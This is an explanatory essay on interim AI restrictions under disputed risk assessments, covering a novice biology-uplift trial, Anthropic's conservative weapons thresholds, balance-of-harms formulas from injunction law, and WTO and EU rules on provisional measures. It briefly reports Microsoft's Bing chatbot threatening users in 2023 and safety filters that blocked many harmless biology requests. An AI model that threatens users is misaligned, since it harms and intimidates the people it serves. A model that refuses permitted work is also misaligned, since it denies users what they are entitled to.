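# Interim measures on AI while risk assessments are disputed

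## What an interim measure is and why disputed assessments call for one

An interim measure is a restriction that a government, court or company adopts before anyone has settled how dangerous something is, and intends to revise, lift or replace once it knows more. Some interim measures are legally binding and others are voluntary. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI at first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that the US government had asked for this limit to allow time for testing, and that it had earlier directed the AI company Anthropic to restrict two models over cybersecurity concerns (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

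Both companies make frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Basing regulation of these models on evidence is difficult because a good study of what one enables people to do takes months, and the companies have usually released a successor by the time the study is published.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management means deciding what to do about it, whether to ban, restrict, warn, or wait. That decision requires information that an estimate of danger doesn't contain, such as what a restriction would cost and who would pay. Some bodies deliberately do only one of the two. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sets out the evidence on AI risks for governments but makes no specific policy recommendations.

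An assessment is contested when qualified experts or responsible agencies disagree about the evidence or about how much evidence is enough. Such disputes arise in four ways, and the distinction matters because more research will settle some disputes but not others. Most of the four have occurred in the debate over whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

Sometimes the data are missing. By 2025 language models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but whether they would help anyone do laboratory work was largely guesswork. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and that they were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. Bengio and colleagues note that it remains hard to tell how far material barriers still hold back people who want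 such weapons.

Experts can also read the same data differently. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to additional non-public material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from finding the risk high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models to report their test results, shows a clearer disagreement among chemistry experts. Anthropic asked specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone developing a weapon. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, the score for no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search.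 Each rated a scenario developed with the model, so part of the split may come from how they used it.

People who agree on the facts may still apply different thresholds for action. Suppose two regulators accept that a model raises a novice's chance of finishing a laboratory task by 40%. One might restrict the model for any measurable increase, the other only if the chance doubled. Chemical regulators have disagreed in this way for decades. A comparison by Lofstedt, cited in the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, found no consensus within Europe on when to regulate a substance because it can cause harm and when to consider how likely the harm is in practice. Britain gave more weight to likelihood than Sweden did. However, the OECD concludes from the wider literature that governments have no consistent national style, and that how cautious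 they are depends on the particular risk.

Finally, agencies may have different mandates. A biosecurity office has to answer for an attack it failed to prevent, while a medical research funder has to answer for a vaccine project that stalled because a model would not discuss viruses. Both offices would be right to weigh the same estimate differently, and no experiment could resolve that difference.

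### A trial that found little and a company that assumed the worst

Two documents from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. One is a paper by Hong and colleagues, who ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do dual-use laboratory work, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The other is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22.

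The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so these cannot explain a weak result. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task.

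The finding is real but less reassuring than the headline suggests. Only nine people finished the sequence in either group, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. As a result, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled them, the chance would have been 73%.

Some results also suggested that AI may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (some hindrance) to 2.62.

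Anthropic nevertheless treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not treat Opus 5.5 as having reached the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

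Both documents can be reasonable, partly because they are about different models. The trial tested AI from mid-2025, more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The users differ too, though not greatly. About 81% of the participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were fairly similar to the people CB-1 describes. But they worked alone and could not study the tasks at home, and a group planning a weapon would not face those restrictions. Skill probably matters as well. Anthropic observed that when outside specialists and others probed Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while people who didn't carried them forward. Some of those who turn to AI for such work do have training. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic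 (2026) listed biological misuse among the activity it had disrupted since December 2025, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the people it blocked were scientists. This is evidence that trained people try to use AI for such work, but it doesn't show how much the models helped them.

The largest difference is in the standard of proof. In a trial of this kind, researchers assume that AI makes no difference unless the data are hard to explain that way. Anthropic, by contrast, concedes in the card for Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and says that it has "conservatively" treated its models as passing. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 in these tests. The trial's pooled range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, which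 means a doubling. If a doubling is the level worth worrying about, the data rule out neither possibility, so the conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof.

Even so, Anthropic's evidence is not strong. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221, and it narrowly passed the company's threshold on two long planning exercises. In a test of designing DNA to evade DNA suppliers' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. The models in the trial had also beaten experts on written tests, yet the beginners who used them still mostly failed. High scores are a poor basis for saying that a model helps amateurs, but they are a reason to suspect that it could, and Anthropic's position is defensible because it claims only that suspicion.

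### The evidence dilemma

A decision about a suspected danger can go wrong through a false alarm, which restricts something safe, or a missed harm, which leaves something dangerous unrestricted. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these errors the "evidence dilemma" and build their report around it. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm in the meantime. A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

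AI companies have already faced this dilemma in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Such safeguards can also block too much. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its Claude Fable 5 model blocked by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company had therefore become willing to answer most of the requests it previously blocked.

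The best-known answer to the dilemma is the precautionary principle, a family of rules which hold that a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protective action. The European Commission adopted a version in 2000 as part of risk management, for cases where "scientific uncertainty precludes a full assessment of the risk". Taleb and colleagues, quoted by the OECD, would reserve the principle for cases where the possible outcome is ruin, and would then refuse any action that could lead to it.

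A well-known difficulty with the precautionary principle is that inaction can be dangerous too. The OECD gives the example of nuclear power. Opponents in the early 1990s invoked precaution against reactors because of accidents and long-lived waste, but given climate change, building them might be the precautionary choice. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in biology, where a filter that hinders a would-be attacker may also delay someone working on a treatment. So the principle permits early action but doesn't settle which action is the cautious one, how severe it should be, or when it should stop.

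### The six parts of an interim measure

An interim measure is an attempt to avoid the dilemma by acting early in a way that can be reversed if later evidence warrants it. Its success depends on its design, which always has six parts. The table shows them, using Anthropic's protections for models that may have reached CB-1 as an example.

| Part | What it settles | Anthropic's CB-1 protections |
|---|---|---|
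| Trigger | The observation, fixed in advance or judged at the time, that starts, tightens or relaxes the measure | Signs in testing that a model could help people with basic training make a weapon |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the decision-maker must be that the trigger has occurred | Low: the company assumes the threshold is crossed when it cannot be confident either way |
| Scope | The products, uses and people covered | Requests that its filters catch, with exemptions for approved users |
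| Duration | How long the measure runs without a fresh decision | Until the company changes it |
| Duty to gather evidence | Who has to find out more | The company, under its own policy of regular testing and publication |
| Exit condition | What someone must show, or what date must pass, for the measure to end | The company's own judgment |

The trigger and the standard of evidence are easy to confuse. Two authorities may adopt the same trigger, "the model helps novices", but act differently because one requires a trial showing that it does and the other accepts a worrying test score. The standard of evidence was the largest difference between the trial and the system card.

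How long a measure lasts is also separate from the condition for ending it. A measure can lapse on a fixed date although nobody has learned anything, or continue for years because nobody said what would count as enough reassurance. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic announced a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The margin will stay while the company works to reduce how often its cybersecurity filters block harmless requests. Outsiders can learn from such a promise what has to improve, but not by how much.

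An interim measure needs to include a duty to gather evidence, because if nobody has the job of studying the question, the assessment will be just as disputed when the measure ends. A restriction may also make the missing evidence harder to get, since people who cannot use a product gain no experience of it.

Four designs recur in law and policy. A freeze order forbids a change, such as a sale or merger, until a court or agency has decided the case. Conditional permission lets someone sell or use a product on stated conditions while further evidence comes in. A tiered response is a series of increasingly strong measures, each with its own trigger. A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it, and lawmakers can attach one to any of the other three.

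## Deciding whether to act now: error costs, irreversibility and the value of waiting

Judges regularly have to act before they know who is right. A trial can take years, so a judge may first issue a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the court decides the case. Either issuing or refusing the injunction may turn out to be a mistake. The method some judges use to decide which mistake to risk also works for regulators, with a few changes.

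### The balance-of-harms rule

The law professor John Leubsdorf set out the method in a 1978 article, *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*, and Judge Richard Posner later turned it into a formula. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) reviewed an order that kept a contract in force between a maker of surgical staplers and the distributor it had tried to drop. The distributor was holding unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. The maker was insolvent, so winning at trial might bring the distributor little money. But the order also required the struggling maker to keep doing business with the distributor, and two months later the maker filed for bankruptcy.

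Let P be the probability that the party asking for the order is in the right. If the judge refuses, the refusal is a mistake with probability P, and that party suffers the harm. If the judge agrees, the order is a mistake with probability 1 − P, and the other party suffers. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives the expected cost of each course, and the judge should choose the cheaper one. For a regulator, this becomes the balance-of-harms rule. Act now if:

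P × (harm of wrongly waiting) > (1 − P) × (harm of wrongly acting)

A danger doesn't have to be more likely than not to justify interim measures. Leubsdorf imagined a poor man suing a welfare agency for an extra $20 a month, in a case lasting five months. If the agency paid during the lawsuit and then won, it would lose $100. If the man went without the money and then won, he would lose $160, because the payments would have let him buy food more cheaply in bulk. Neither could recover the loss afterwards. The man had a 40% chance of winning, so his expected loss was $64 and the agency's was $60. He should therefore get the payments during the lawsuit, even though he would probably lose the case.

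Only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm that a later decision or payment could not undo. In the stapler case, Posner gave the maker's losses less weight because the distributor had posted a $5 million bond, which the maker could claim against if the order proved wrong. A company that a regulator wrongly restricts usually has no such bond to claim against, so more of its losses belong in the calculation. Harm to outsiders can count for or against a restriction, and outsiders are usually a regulator's main concern.

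### Why a partial restriction can pass when a ban fails

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new product is dangerous. (These numbers are invented.) If the product is dangerous, leaving it alone will do 200 units of harm. A full ban would prevent all of that harm, but would do 100 units of harm if the product is safe. The expected harm of wrongly waiting is 10% of 200, or 20, and the expected harm of wrongly banning is 90% of 100, or 90, so the regulator should not ban the product.

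Suppose the regulator could instead limit sales to vetted customers. This would prevent 70% of the harm, or 140 units, and would cause a loss of only 10 units if it proved unnecessary. The expected benefit is then 14 units and the expected loss is 9, so the regulator should act.

The break-even probability, above which a measure is worth taking, is the cost if needless divided by the sum of that cost and the harm prevented. For the ban it is 100 ÷ 300, about 33%. For the partial restriction it is 10 ÷ 150, about 7%. This is the core argument for partial measures. The regulator gives up 30% of the protection but saves 90% of the cost, so a much lower probability of harm justifies acting. The argument depends on the restriction preventing more harm per unit of cost than the ban. A restriction that cost 10 but prevented only 20 units of harm would have a break-even probability of 33%, the same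 as the ban.

Passing the test only means that a measure is better than doing nothing. At a probability of 40%, the ban also passes, but the partial restriction remains the better choice until the probability reaches 60%.

Courts can ignore the defendant's losses from an order that turns out to be justified, because the defendant had no right to do what the order stopped. Regulators can't ignore the losses from a justified ban, because it deprives people of the product's benefits even if the product is dangerous. Counting the losses whether or not the product is dangerous raises the ban's break-even point to 50% but barely changes the partial restriction's.

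### Waiting for a test result

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator makes one decision and does not revisit it. Interim decisions, however, will be reviewed. Brooks (2023) argues that this later review, more than uncertainty, distinguishes preliminary hearings, and that courts should therefore weigh the option value of their choices, which is the value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

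The idea that waiting has value when a decision can't be reversed comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked in 1974 when a society should develop a wilderness if it can't restore the land afterwards but may later learn how valuable the land was. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) explains that the chance to learn is a reason not to develop early, because a society that waits can still build later if the wilderness turns out to be worth little. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year as Arrow and Fisher. Gollier and colleagues later found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early limits on harms that build up irreversibly, but only under particular assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or how the risks are distributed.

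Suppose the product in the example is a file that anyone can copy. Nobody can recall it once it is released, and if it is dangerous, it will cause all 200 units of harm. A test will show in two months whether it is dangerous. If the cost of a restriction builds up evenly over a year, then over those two months the ban costs about 17 units and the partial restriction about 1.7.

| Measure | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Cost if needless | Expected harm of waiting against acting, at P = 10% | Break-even probability |
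|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting ban | 200 | 100 | 20 against 90 | 33% |
| Lasting partial restriction | 140 | 10 | 14 against 9 | 7% |
| Two-month ban | 200 | 17 | 20 against 15 | 8% |
| Two-month partial restriction | 140 | 1.7 | 14 against 1.5 | 1% |

Although the ban fails as a lasting measure, it passes as a two-month hold because the test guarantees that a needless ban will end early. The partial restriction still does better at a probability of 10%, but the ban now does better from 20% instead of 60%. A regulator who can count on lifting a measure soon therefore has reason to choose a stronger one.

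The table also shows the value of the test. Without the test, the regulator's best choice is the lasting partial restriction, which beats doing nothing by 5 units. With it, the best choice is the two-month version, which beats doing nothing by 12.5 units. The information is worth the difference, 7.5 units, and the regulator should pay no more than that for it. The test has no value if the regulator would keep the restriction whatever the result.

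Real tests are rarely so decisive. Suppose that before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, someone had thought it 10% likely that AI doubled beginners' odds of success. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting such an effect and the usual 5% risk of a false positive, so its null result should have lowered the 10% estimate only to about 7%. In the example, that would leave the regulator almost exactly at the break-even point for the lasting partial restriction, after months of work by a large research team.

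### What a delay can destroy

Irreversibility can also count against acting. A company that loses its market during a restriction may never win it back, and a patient may die while a restriction delays research that would have produced a treatment. In the stapler case, Posner counted the costs of a bankruptcy that the order might trigger. Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts should also count the permanent gains a mistaken order gives the wrong party, because the prospect of such gains distorts behavior. A regulator following this advice would worry about rivals who lobby for a restriction in order to take over the market.

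The two-month ban in the example is worth imposing only if it would cost less than about 22 when it turns out to be unnecessary. The cost may be higher for frontier models, which companies replace within months. If a product stays competitive for only six months, a two-month ban uses up a third of its life and costs 33. The ban's expected cost is then 30 and its expected benefit 20, so it is not worth imposing. The two-month partial restriction still is, with an expected benefit of 14 and an expected cost of 3.

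Interim measures can also prevent regulators from gathering evidence. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) points out that a court learns more about the effects of a new regulation under challenge if the regulation operates than if the court suspends it. Bray therefore prefers narrow orders, which protect the person who sued and leave the rule in force for everyone else, so that the court can compare the two groups. The same reasoning gives regulators a second argument for partial measures, because researchers can study a product's effects if some people can use it.

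Bray is also wary of assuming that judges will change their minds, because a judge who has publicly predicted the outcome of a case tends to stick with the prediction. Bray recommends putting time limits on more orders and having the parties propose milestones that would show whether to extend or dissolve them. A regulator who has announced that a product may be dangerous is probably under similar pressure. If so, the table understates the harm of the two-month ban.

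### The wait-and-monitor range

Kaivanto builds the quality of the evidence into the rule, using signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when a noisy reading should count as an alarm. Safe products sometimes look dangerous in tests, and vice versa, so the regulator needs a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the ratio of the two expected harms that the balance-of-harms rule compares.

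For the lasting ban in the example, the ratio is 90 to 20, or 4.5, so the regulator should ban the product only after a result at least 4.5 times as likely to come from a dangerous product as from a safe one. For the lasting partial restriction, the ratio is 9 to 14, or about 0.64, so the regulator should restrict the product unless the result is more than about 1.6 times as likely to come from a safe product as from a dangerous one.

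When the ratio is very low, almost no result that current science can produce would be reassuring enough, so the regulator should restrict at once. Kaivanto calls this a red light. When the ratio is very high, almost no result would be alarming enough, and the light is green. Ratios in between fall in an amber "wait-and-monitor" range, where the next result could change the decision, so it makes sense to wait for it.

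A trial as sensitive as the one by Hong and colleagues would be about seven times as likely to find an effect if there was a doubling as if there was none, and about two-thirds as likely to find nothing. The ban's ratio of 4.5 falls between those figures, so the regulator should wait for the result before imposing a ban. The partial restriction's ratio of 0.64 falls just below the lower figure, so neither result would justify lifting it and there is no reason to wait. Kaivanto stresses that whether to act can be decided only for a specific measure. A regulator can therefore enforce a milder measure while waiting for evidence on a ban.

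The amber range shrinks as the tests get worse, and disappears if they are no better than chance. Kaivanto uses this to explain why arguments about technology become polarized. People who distrust the science treat its results as uninformative and rely on their own view of how harmful each kind of error would be, so some demand a shutdown and others demand no restrictions.

However, the method requires a list of the possible harms and losses, and Kaivanto concludes that nobody can make one for general-purpose AI models, because their uses are open-ended. This is a serious limit, since most of the current argument is about these models. The method is easier to apply to a narrow measure against a specific danger, such as a filter on virology questions. Even then, the list would be incomplete, because the filter would also block some research that nobody has yet thought of doing.

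### Three objections to weighing harms

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, would forbid every option, because inaction can be dangerous too. This objection holds for the strictest versions. Kaivanto quotes one from 2002 that would block a risky activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur", a standard that few restrictions could themselves meet. But the objection doesn't apply to the balance-of-harms rule, which compares the options and always permits at least one.

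Sunstein's point still matters for the arithmetic, because measures have side effects. When governments phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and their higher price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Kaivanto counts such effects as harms of the measure, whether or not the original danger is real. If the partial restriction in the example drives some customers to a worse product and so does 5 units of harm, the comparison becomes 13.5 against 13.5, and it no longer favors acting.

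A more basic difficulty is that P may be unknowable. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at nearly all mental work), because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, similarly did not believe that anyone could put numbers on the terms of Posner's formula. Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, objects that the terms are not single numbers even in theory, since each stands for a range of possible developments. Posner had presented the formula only as an aid to thinking, not as a new legal standard.

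Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz proposed that courts rely less on estimates of who is likely to win, and grant an injunction to anyone who has some legal claim and posts a bond covering the other side's losses. Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, replied that courts should keep considering who is likely to win. A regulator could copy the proposal only by compensating companies for restrictions that prove needless.

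A regulator rarely needs to know the exact probability of the danger, only whether it is above or below the break-even point. In the example, two experts who put the probability at 10% and 50% should both choose the partial restriction over a lasting ban or no measure at all. A regulator can therefore adopt interim measures while the risk assessment is still disputed. However, the harms are often as disputed as the probability. If the danger would do 100 units of harm instead of 200, the partial restriction's break-even point rises to 12.5%, so the restriction is no longer justified at a probability of 10%.

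The rule works worst with tiny probabilities of vast harm. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion units of harm gives an expected harm of 1,000 units, ten times the cost of the ban. At one in 100 million, the expected harm is 10 units, too little to justify the ban. No one could distinguish those two probabilities from the evidence, so the decision would rest on a guess. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any measure with a finite cost. The same reasoning can also be used against a ban, since delay might conceivably block a discovery that would have prevented some other catastrophe.

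One common remedy is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability. Kaivanto thinks it is a mistake to look at the probability alone, because the right threshold depends on the costs of error and on how good the tests are. Bray describes a filter for courts that seems more practical, under which a judge should refuse an order, however grave the alleged harm, unless there is a serious question about who is right. A regulator could likewise ask for a specific reason to suspect a danger before weighing anything. This filter could miss an unprecedented danger, which may leave no trace until it does its damage.

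### How much evidence to demand before regulating AI

That weakness is central to a dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar appeal to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at severe future risks from AI.

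Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study, and can make the missing evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded. Calls for more evidence have also been used to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

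Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues want the first regulations to help people identify and study the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends policies that generate evidence, and it counts modelling, simulations and historical experience as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster.

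The balance-of-harms rule partly supports both positions. A highly committal policy, such as the ban with its 33% break-even, costs a great deal if it proves unnecessary, so it should need stronger evidence. A duty to run and publish tests costs much less. In the example, the two-month test would be worth requiring at any cost below 7.5, although it prevents no harm by itself.

They still differ over how to treat a lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues hold that it can be a reason to act. Whether they are right depends on why the evidence is lacking. If many capable people have looked for a danger and found nothing, P should fall, which weakens the case for any restriction. If nobody has looked, or the company has kept its results to itself, P should stay roughly where it was. The regulator then has good reason to demand the results and, in the meantime, to impose restrictions that would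 do little harm if the product proves safe.

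## The conditions that trade and food law place on provisional measures

A regulator who restricts a product until more evidence arrives could stop looking for the evidence. Trade law forbids this, partly because governments sometimes present protection for their own farmers as protection of health. The rule, one of the most exact legal formulas for acting on incomplete science, is Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health.

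Under the agreement's general rule, a government may not maintain a health measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 is the exception. It allows a provisional measure on four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available, including what international organizations know and what other countries have done.
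3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled in 1999 that a measure must meet all four conditions. The first two apply when a government adopts the measure, and the last two apply for as long as the measure stays in force. A measure can therefore be lawful at first and become unlawful later, even if the danger has not changed.

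None of the main disputes was decided on the second condition, but it rules out acting on no information at all, much like the filter Bray describes for courts.

### The duties to investigate and review

In the 1999 case *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, the United States challenged Japan's requirement that exporters of fruit and nuts prove that quarantine treatment killed pests on each variety separately. An exporter whose treatment worked on one variety of apple had to test it again on the next, which the United States considered unnecessary. One of the experts advising the panel thought neither side had a scientific case. Japan was relying on a few experiments that showed a difference between varieties, among many that did not. The expert called the American assumption that one treatment would work on every variety, including future ones, "something along the order of intuition", and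 regretted that nobody had set up a research program to test whether variety mattered.

Japan lost because the data it had collected did not address whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. The Appellate Body noted that Article 5.7 does not prescribe a method of research or require any particular result. A government only has to seek information that bears on the risk in question.

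It had also waited too long to review the measure. The reasonable period for a review depends on how hard the missing information is to get and on the nature of the measure. The duty to review had existed only since January 1995, but the panel had found that the information would be relatively easy to collect, so four years was too long. By the same reasoning, a regulator that needs a ten-year study should get much more time than one that needs a two-month test.

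Japan argued that it should keep the exemption as long as it met the first two conditions, but the Appellate Body refused to separate them from the other two. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, identifies a difficulty when a government validly adopts a provisional measure and then refuses to do the research. If the measure is struck down, people lose protection against a danger that may be real because their government failed to do the research, but keeping the measure leaves the duty to investigate with little effect.

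### Insufficient evidence and uncertainty

Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It defended the restrictions mainly by arguing that the evidence for them was sufficient. In case that failed, it also argued that the evidence was insufficient and the restrictions were provisional. It lost on both points in *Japan – Apples* (2003).

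After hearing from experts, the panel found that the risk of apples spreading fire blight was negligible. An infected apple would have to pass the bacteria to a living tree in Japan, and no experiment had shown this happening. Scientists and growers had studied the disease for about 200 years. Japan replied that this work had still not explained how fire blight crosses oceans, and that such "unresolved uncertainty" should be enough for a provisional measure.

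The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, whether in numbers or in words. Uncertainty alone does not make evidence insufficient. If several good studies put the chance of an outbreak at between 1% and 3%, the true figure is uncertain, but a government can still assess the risk. It can't do so if the only studies are badly flawed and put the chance at anywhere from zero to 90%. The Appellate Body accepted that evidence can be insufficient even on a heavily studied question, if the studies have not produced reliable results.

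The ruling also shows that an adequate assessment must connect a harm to a cause. The Appellate Body remarked that a "risk of cancer" means nothing on its own under the agreement, whereas a risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes does. Japan's assessment had considered all possible carriers of fire blight together, although young nursery trees are a known source of its spread and harvested fruit is not.

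### When new studies unsettle old ones

A harder problem arises when scientists have already assessed a risk and new findings then cast doubt on their work. This happened in the long dispute over hormone-treated beef. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the European studies showed a general cancer risk from hormones but did not examine the residues in treated meat.

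According to a note by Sungjoon Cho, reprinted in a casebook from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), Europe kept the ban, and the United States, with the WTO's permission, imposed retaliatory tariffs worth $116.8 million. Europe also commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it made the ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanent because its scientific committee had concluded that the substance could both start and promote tumors. It made the ban on the other five provisional, saying there was too little evidence to assess them.

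But international experts had already assessed those five. In 2008 a panel decided that evidence that was once sufficient becomes insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence calls its fundamental precepts into question. As the Appellate Body recounts, the panel applied this test strictly. New detection methods suggested that children naturally have much less oestradiol than scientists had thought, which could make small residues in meat more important. The panel gave this little weight because nobody had yet validated the methods and the findings did not concern the other five hormones. An expert also said that an accurate safe intake could not yet be set for one of the five, trenbolone, but later explained that a less accurate risk assessment was still possible. The panel found the evidence on trenbolone sufficient.

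The Appellate Body overturned the panel's test as too demanding. It held that evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the old evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment. A government therefore doesn't have to wait for a scientific revolution, but it needs more than a suspicion that the old studies are out of date.

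The Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated Europe unfairly in its choice of experts. Two of them had helped produce the international assessments that Europe was disputing. One answered 59 of the panel's 62 questions and the other answered 45. The panel had struggled to find anyone else. It considered only six of the available candidates to have extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one party objected to each of them. In a small field, those best able to judge whether the evidence is sufficient may have produced it themselves.

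The Appellate Body did not decide whether the five provisional bans were lawful. The two sides settled in 2009, and Europe agreed to import more untreated beef. The provisional bans were still in force more than 20 years after Europe adopted them, which shows that a duty to review can be weak when it has no deadline.

### The European test

In 2000 Italy suspended trade in foods made from four types of genetically modified maize, and two tribunals considered its decree under different tests. The first was the EU's Court of Justice, in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003). It held that governments may take protective measures before it is clear whether the risks are real and how serious they are, a passage that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites in support of regulating AI. But the court also said that a government may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.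 It must first assess the risk as fully as the circumstances allow and have specific evidence that the measure is necessary. The court left the Italian judges to decide whether the decree met this standard.

The second was a WTO panel, which in *EC – Biotech* (2006) examined the Italian decree along with eight other national bans on EU-approved genetically modified products. The panel found that Article 5.7 did not apply, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products and the evidence had therefore been sufficient for an assessment. It ruled against all nine bans. It also found that the EU's general moratorium on new approvals had caused undue delay. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, concludes from the case that governments should not use approval procedures as a de facto ban.

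Under the panel's reasoning, one authority's completed assessment can stop another authority from taking provisional measures. This is a problem when the second authority is acting because it distrusts the first. Since the 2008 hormones ruling, the second authority could still justify provisional measures if it could point to respectable new evidence.

Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law of 2002 sets a general rule on provisional measures. It resembles Article 5.7 but has a different trigger.

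| | WTO, Article 5.7 | EU, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment | A possible harm to health, with scientific uncertainty remaining |
| Basis | Available pertinent information | An assessment of available information |
| Further research | The government must seek it | The measure applies until more information arrives, but the article does not say who must seek it |
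| Review | Within a reasonable period | Within a reasonable period |

Under Article 7, uncertainty is enough once a government has identified a possible harm, which Japan could arguably have done. A government in Japan's position might therefore meet the European condition and still lose at the WTO.

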